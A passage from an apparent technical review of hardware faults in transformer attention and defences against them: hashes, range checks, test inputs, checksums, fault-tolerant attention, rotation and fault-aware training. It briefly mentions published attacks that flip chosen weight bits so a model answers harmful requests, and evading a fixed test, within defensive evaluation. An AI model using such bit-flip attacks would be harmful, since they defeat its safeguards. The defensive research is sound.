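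No experiment has confirmed this calculation. A small learnt gain on the feature during normalisation would reduce the effect proportionally. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbing certain parameters closely tied to massive activations made a model's performance collapse. That result supports the general idea but does not test the key and value parameters that read these activations.

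Experiments that corrupt heads are much rarer than experiments that remove them. In Rahman and Qian's simulations of analog noise, the attention weights of most heads in RoBERTa stayed fairly stable during question answering, but those of a small group, mostly in the higher layers, changed much more. This may be because the higher layers also receive the errors of all the layers below, not because they are more fragile. Attention became more spread out in more than half of the heads. Rahman and Qian measured how much each head's attention weights changed, but not how those changes affected the answer. In a head with an attention sink, even a moderate spread could matter, because attention shifts from the first token to tokens with longer value vectors.

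## Detecting, locating and repairing a fault

The formulas so far predict the effects of a known fault. An operator usually has to work backwards, from a model's odd behavior to the faulty weight causing it. Symptoms narrow the search a little, but finding the weight usually requires something recorded before the fault, such as a hash, a saved output or a clean copy of the model.

### What the symptoms suggest

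A badly corrupted model may repeat itself, switch languages or produce nonsense. It may also become less certain about the next token. McCourt and colleagues zeroed random parts of the matrix products in ordinary models and found that the next-token probabilities spread over more tokens, as if someone had raised the sampling temperature (the setting that makes a model's choices more random). The faults also scrambled the token scores in a way that changing the temperature could not undo. These symptoms don't show that the fault is in attention, because faults in the feed-forward part can cause them too.

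Internal values are more informative.

| What the operator sees in one layer | Fault it suggests | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| One query head leaves its usual attention sink or fixes on a few tokens | $W_Q$ | Wrong input from an earlier layer |
| All query heads that share a key head change together | $W_K$ | Wrong input from an earlier layer |
| Attention weights look normal, but one coordinate of the head's output is huge | $W_V$ | An unusually large input feature |
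| One entry of the residual stream is huge at most tokens | $W_O$ or the last feed-forward matrix | An error carried over from an earlier layer |

A value fault in one layer makes the queries and keys in later layers wrong, so a head with a strange attention pattern may have correct parameters. A large activation doesn't prove a fault, because many models without faults have massive activations. Some harmful faults leave no visible sign. In the example with the red and blue keys, a flip in $W_K$ reversed the answer, but the new attention weights, 0.287 and 0.713, look ordinary.

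Saved internal values remove much of the ambiguity about where a fault is. Errors only travel forwards through the layers, so the operator can find the faulty layer by rerunning a saved prompt and looking for the first layer whose output has changed. If that layer's input, keys and values match the saved ones but its queries differ, the fault is in the query projection. The position of the wrong query coordinate identifies the row of $W_Q$, and therefore the head. The error in that coordinate varies from token to token in proportion to one input feature, which identifies the column.

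The table of attention scores also helps distinguish computation faults from memory faults. A computation fault that produces one wrong query corrupts a row, and one that produces one wrong key corrupts a column, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues. A memory fault that leaves a wrong parameter in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can change scores throughout the table.

### Hashes and range checks

A hash function turns a block of data into a short fingerprint, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The operator hashes each matrix while the model is known to be correct, then hashes it again later and compares the results. The check doesn't require running the model, and it detects even a flip in the lowest mantissa bit. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) uses hashes to find which matrices differ between a corrupted model and a clean copy.

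Hashing each row separately also narrows the search to a single head. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the 4,096 rows of $W_Q$ in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take up 128 KiB, about 0.4% of the size of the matrix. If the hash of row 517 differs, the fault is in query head 5.

The software has to hash the copy in GPU memory, because the file on disk may still be correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, each check reads about 16 GB, so an operator would probably run it at intervals, and a fault can do harm between checks. Hashes can't detect computation faults or wrong entries in the KV cache. A reference hash made after the fault will match the corrupted matrix every time.

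A range check flags any parameter whose magnitude exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 2, it catches the exponent flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311, but misses every other single-bit flip in that parameter, including the one that gives 0.32. Some models have a few correct parameters above 2, so a separate limit for each matrix works better. The check cannot detect faults in 8-bit parameters, because every bit pattern is a legal value.

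Intermediate results also have natural limits. A query's attention weights must sum to 1. If the software subtracts the largest score before exponentiating, the sum of the exponentials must lie between 1 and the number of visible tokens. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the maximum and the sum inside the softmax in a similar way. These checks catch errors in the softmax calculation, but not a wrong parameter in $W_Q$ or $W_K$, because the softmax of wrong scores still sums to 1.

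### Test inputs with known outputs

Running a fixed test input checks both the parameters and the calculation. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) stores the model's final output tensor for such an input, taken just before the model picks a token. After each user's prompt, it runs the test again and treats any difference from the stored tensor as a fault.

They flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times for each of ten combinations of model and number format. The table shows four of these combinations.

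| Model and format | Detected with 1 test token (%) | 10 tokens (%) | 200 tokens (%) | 1,000 tokens (%) | Extra time at 200 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, float32 | 47.6 | 84.4 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9 | 69.1 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, float16 | 24.3 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 97.7 | 1.0 |
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integers | 34.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |

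A test with a single token can't detect any finite fault in $W_Q$ or $W_K$, because the token can attend only to itself. These matrices hold only 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters, so this limitation explains a small part of the low detection rate. The rest probably comes from small errors that vanish in rounding. Testing with more tokens gives each error more chances to remain after rounding.

The flips the test missed were mostly in the lowest bits, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The method also detected every attack in a trial on Llama 3.2 3B, in which two published attacks flipped 5 to 25 chosen bits to make the model answer harmful requests. Karamat and colleagues object that a fixed test may leave some parameters unused, and that an attacker who knows the test could choose flips that don't change its result.

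The time figures assume answers of up to 200 tokens. The test takes the same time however long the answer is, so it would take up a larger share of the total time with short answers. The set-up has to match the one that produced the stored reference, or ordinary rounding differences could cause a false alarm.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also repair the fault without reloading the model. The software first clears its caches, in case the error is there, and repeats the test. If the outputs still differ, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference, then finds the affected rows and columns of the matrix.

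The method recovers the correct parameters from stored products of the original matrix with known test vectors. If one parameter in column $j$ has changed by $\delta$, its row's product with a test vector $z$ changes by $\delta z_j$, and dividing by $z_j$ gives $\delta$. Correcting several parameters in the same row requires several test vectors. The method treats the stored bit patterns as integers, so rounding can't affect the result. It can restore up to 50 parameters per layer, needs extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's, and is more than 100 times as fast as a full reload.

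### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication while the model runs. It relies on the fact that projecting the sum of several vectors gives the same result as projecting each vector and adding up the results:

$$W_V(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = v_1 + v_2 + v_3.$$

Huang and colleagues describe this check for language models. In the worked example from earlier sections, $W_V$ is the identity and the tokens are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The tokens sum to $(2,2)$, so their values should too. Suppose a computation fault turns token 2's value from $(0,1)$ into $(8,1)$. The values then sum to $(10,2)$, an error of 8 in the first coordinate.

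A second checksum, which multiplies each token by its position before summing, shows which token is wrong. The expected weighted sum is $(4,5)$, but the actual one is $(20,5)$, a difference of 16 in the first entry. Dividing 16 by the first checksum's difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in token 2. Subtracting 8 from that token's first entry repairs it.

This method fails if the wrong number is in the stored matrix. Suppose the entry in row 1, column 2 of $W_V$ is 8 instead of 0. The values become $(1,0)$, $(8,1)$ and $(9,1)$, which sum to $(18,2)$. But the software also uses the faulty matrix to calculate the expected sum:

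$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 8\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}18\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sums agree, and the fault passes unnoticed.

To catch the fault, the software needs a checksum of the matrix computed before the fault occurred. The column sums of the correct matrix are $(1,1)$, so the entries of token 2's value should add up to 1, but they add up to 9. For tokens 1, 2 and 3, the actual totals exceed the expected ones by 0, 8 and 8. These differences are eight times feature 2, so the fault is in column 2. If the software computes the column sums after the fault, they are $(1,9)$, so the expected total for token 2 is also 9 and the check misses the fault.

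| Check | Value 2 computed wrongly | Wrong entry in stored $W_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, first coordinate | Expected 2, found 10 | Expected 18, found 18 (missed) |
| Column sums from before the fault, token 2 | Expected 1, found 9 | Expected 1, found 9 |
| Column sums from after the fault, token 2 | Expected 1, found 9 | Expected 9, found 9 (missed) |

Even correct column sums can't reveal the fault from token 1, because its second feature is zero. In a real model, rounding keeps the sums from ever matching exactly, so the software has to allow small differences and will miss errors of that size.

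The sum over tokens adds little work to a prompt of 1,000 tokens. But when the model decodes a single text, it processes only one token per step, so the check repeats the whole multiplication. Column sums add only one row to a matrix of 4,096 rows. Both checks require extra memory access, which Huang and colleagues point out is already the main limit on inference speed.

### Fault-tolerant attention

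ATTNChecker, a system by Liang and colleagues, adds checksums to the attention calculation during training. It checks the results of three sections of the calculation, which end with the attention scores, the weighted average of the values, and the output projection. It can repair one computation error per section at a time.

Subtracting the difference can't correct an infinite or NaN entry, so the software finds the bad entry and rebuilds it by subtracting the other entries from the expected sum. In the worked example, suppose the first coordinate of token 2's value becomes infinite. The expected sum is 2 and the other two tokens contribute 1 each, so the correct value is 0.

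Checksums can also come from corrupted data within a single calculation. If a key is already wrong when the model computes the scores, a checksum computed from that key matches the wrong scores. ATTNChecker therefore keeps separate checksums for the rows and columns of the score table, so that at least one of them comes from correct data.

In tests on four older models, Liang and colleagues inserted one infinite, NaN or nearly infinite value per run, covering about 5,000 positions in each matrix. ATTNChecker detected and corrected all of them. It made attention about 11% slower and a whole training step 7% slower on average. Going back to a saved checkpoint and repeating the step took more than twice as long as a normal step. The perfect correction rate applies only to extreme errors in calculated results. Liang and colleagues rely on error-correcting memory to handle memory faults. The parameters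 also change at every training step, so old column sums soon become useless.

Dai and colleagues protect attention during inference. Modern software usually computes attention in one fused GPU program, which works through the keys in blocks and never stores the full table of scores. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that table would hold 67 million numbers per head. Earlier protection methods split the calculation into separate steps and had to store the table. Dai and colleagues put the checksums and range limits inside the fused program, which ran 3.7 to 7.6 times as fast as the split version. The protection increased attention time by 13.9% on average. The program receives finished queries, keys and values, so its checks can't detect that a faulty $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ produced them.

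Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by putting checksums on only the output projection and the feed-forward down-projection. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults, depending on the model and task, while covering about 31% of the matrix computation. They estimated the overhead from the number of operations and did not measure running time.

This selection leaves the query, key and value projections unprotected. Huang and colleagues say they protect matrices that keep or reduce the vector's width. The query, key and value projections in DeepSeek-LLM 7B keep the width at 4,096, so the rule should include them, but the other two matrices that fit the rule account for all of the reported 30.57% share. A model with a faulty $W_V$ would therefore pass all the checks.

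Another of their methods generates the first token of the answer twice and starts again if the two differ. It caught 82% of the computation faults that reduced accuracy, and it delayed the first token by 3.4%. It would be a poor test for a wrong parameter, which affects both attempts in much the same way.

### Locating the fault with and without a clean copy

When the operator knows that a model is faulty but has no hashes, BitFlipScope can narrow the search. If a clean copy is available, it runs both models on the same inputs and compares their hidden vectors after each layer. It identifies the first faulty layer as the earliest one where the difference is larger than almost all differences seen between two clean runs. It then checks whether attention or the feed-forward part differs more, hashes the matrices in that part, and compares individual parameters only in the matrix that doesn't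 match. For a model with 16 layers, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

Karamat and colleagues tested single bit flips in the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices of four layers in each of two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method found the fault every time, and replacing the corrupted matrix with the clean one always restored normal accuracy. The cached keys and values still have to be rebuilt after the repair, and the fault may return if the memory cell is permanently damaged.

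If there is no clean copy, the method changes how much each layer adds to the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ it multiplies the contribution $F_\ell$ by a factor $\alpha$:

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + \alpha F_\ell(r_\ell).$$

Small changes in $\alpha$ hardly affect the loss in a healthy layer, but in a corrupted layer, raising $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies the error and increases the loss, while lowering it reduces the loss. For each layer, the software tries eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4 and adds up the absolute changes in loss. It then looks for a layer whose total is far above the others. With 32 layers, this takes 256 runs over a set of questions with known answers, and 64 questions were enough to rank the corrupted layer first. If two layers are faulty, the software silences the worse one and repeats the search.

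This version also found the right layer in all eight tests, four in each model, and raised no false alarms on a clean Llama 3.2 3B. However, it can't identify which matrix in the layer is wrong. Its only repair is to remove the layer's whole contribution, including that of the healthy heads.

| Model | MMLU accuracy before the fault (%) | After one bit flip (%) | After removing the layer's contribution (%) |
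|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 3.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0 | 3.9 | 56.0 |

The repair recovers about 80% of the lost accuracy, but the models still score 10 and 13 points below normal. Karamat and colleagues chose the flipped bits with an attack method that searches for the most damaging ones, which made the faulty layers easy to recognise. A milder fault, such as one that disturbs a single retrieval head, might hardly change the loss on short multiple-choice questions.

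### Spreading the risk with a rotation

Another approach is to change the model beforehand so that no single parameter can do so much harm. *Rotated Robustness* does this by mixing the input features. If $R$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then

$$Wx = (W R^\top)(R x),$$

so the software can store $W R^\top$, rotate the input while the model runs, and get the same result apart from rounding.

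The basic step turns two features $(a,b)$ into $\big((a+b)/\sqrt2,\ (a-b)/\sqrt2\big)$. For example, a feature of 6 paired with a zero becomes two features of 4.24. Repeating the step spreads the large feature further, and over 512 features it adds only 0.27 to each. A fault in a parameter that previously multiplied the large feature therefore does much less damage. The method mixes the largest features most thoroughly.

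Rotation preserves the sum of the squared features, so it doesn't change the mean squared error in the layer's output if every parameter is equally likely to be wrong by the same amount. It does remove the rare extreme errors. In $W_Q$, rotation reduces the input feature in the score-change formula but not the key coordinate, so a fault in a row with large key coordinates can still be serious.

The random-flip trials described earlier also tested this defence. A failure is again a perplexity above 100.

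| Model | Failures without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst with rotation | Worst with uniform rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 15.52 | 15.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 153 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 934 | 6.36 | 6.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 8.43 | 8.39 |

The last column shows results for an existing method that rotates all features equally to make low-bit rounding more accurate. It did just as well against random flips, so the extra handling of large features made no difference there. That handling did help in the three smallest of eight models when an attacker picked the most harmful bits. In OPT-125M, for example, perplexity passed 100 after 79 flips, compared with 40 under uniform rotation. Without a defence, all eight models failed within 2 to 18 flips.

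On an H200 GPU, the rotation made prefill 5% to 14% slower and decoding 0.5% to 10% slower. It protects only the 8-bit parameters of the linear layers, not their scales or the normalisation gains. It would probably help much less in a float16 model, because an error of 1,311 multiplied by a feature of 0.27 is still large.

Huang and colleagues stored only the down-projection of Phi-3.5-mini in 8 bits, which limits the largest errors there. This raised accuracy on science questions from 81.76% to 83.01% when there was a computation fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when there was none. On these figures, the change raises overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 40% of the questions, far more than any ordinary hardware would produce.

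### Training a model to tolerate faults

McCourt and colleagues instead exposed models to faults throughout training. To imitate the low-voltage chip described earlier, they set blocks of four numbers in each matrix product to zero at random, each with probability $p$. They did this in the query, key, value and output projections, the query–key products, the weighted average of the values, and all three feed-forward matrices. Everything else, including the softmax and normalisation, was free of faults. Each text got a new random pattern of faults, so a model couldn't learn to work around one particular pattern.

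The experiments covered thousands of Llama-style models trained on web text, with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters and 17 fault rates from 0 to 0.2. They took 40,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers trained ordinary models with 50 million parameters on different amounts of text, then ran them with faults. At high enough fault rates, more training made the predictions worse. They suggest that longer training makes a model depend more on a few unusually large parameters and activations, and cite earlier work that found more of these as training went on. Fault-trained models of the same size avoided this problem up to the fault rate used in training, regardless of how much text they were trained on.

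Fault-trained models still need more parameters than fault-free models to reach the same loss. To measure the difference, McCourt and colleagues compare a fault-trained model of $N$ parameters with a fault-free model that reaches the same loss, and call the fault-free model's size $\eta$. If a fault-trained model with 900 million parameters only matches a fault-free one with 450 million, $\eta/N$ is 0.5. Fault-trained models also needed more training text, and the extra amount grew with the fault rate.

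The main finding concerns how $\eta/N$ changes with size. In ordinary models, the part of the loss that depends on size falls as a power of $N$. The fault-trained models needed an additional term:

$$L_N = e^{\alpha_0 - \alpha_1 n - \alpha_2 n^2}, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{4\times 10^7}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_2$ is zero without faults and positive with them, so the benefit of extra parameters increases as the model grows. The ratio $\eta/N$ therefore falls with size at first and then rises. Simply keeping several copies of every number would make $\eta/N$ fall continually. The published curves assume unlimited training text, so they rely partly on the fitted formula, but McCourt and colleagues report the same trend in the data without the fit.

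They measured this trend only up to about a billion parameters. For larger models, they conjecture that if the fault rate is below some threshold, $\eta/N$ never falls below a fixed positive value, however large the model. They compare this to efficient error-correcting codes, whose overhead stays a constant fraction of the data, but they have not looked for such codes inside the models.

With a positive $\alpha_2$, the fitted formula eventually makes $\eta/N$ greater than 1, which would mean that a model with faults outperforms a fault-free one of the same size. The formula must therefore stop holding before that point. If faults raise the lowest loss that any model can reach, $\eta/N$ will eventually fall towards zero. If they don't, it could level off near 1. The experiments can't distinguish these outcomes, because none of the models came close to the lowest possible loss and the fits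 assumed the same minimum at every fault rate.

An exponent flip in a stored parameter is also far larger than the simulated faults, and it lasts from one text to the next. McCourt and colleagues did not test whether their models would survive such a flip.

They estimate that extending the experiment to models of about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours. They propose starting with small models trained on simple datasets, which needs less compute. In that setting a model can get close to the lowest possible loss, and the two outcomes should be easier to tell apart.
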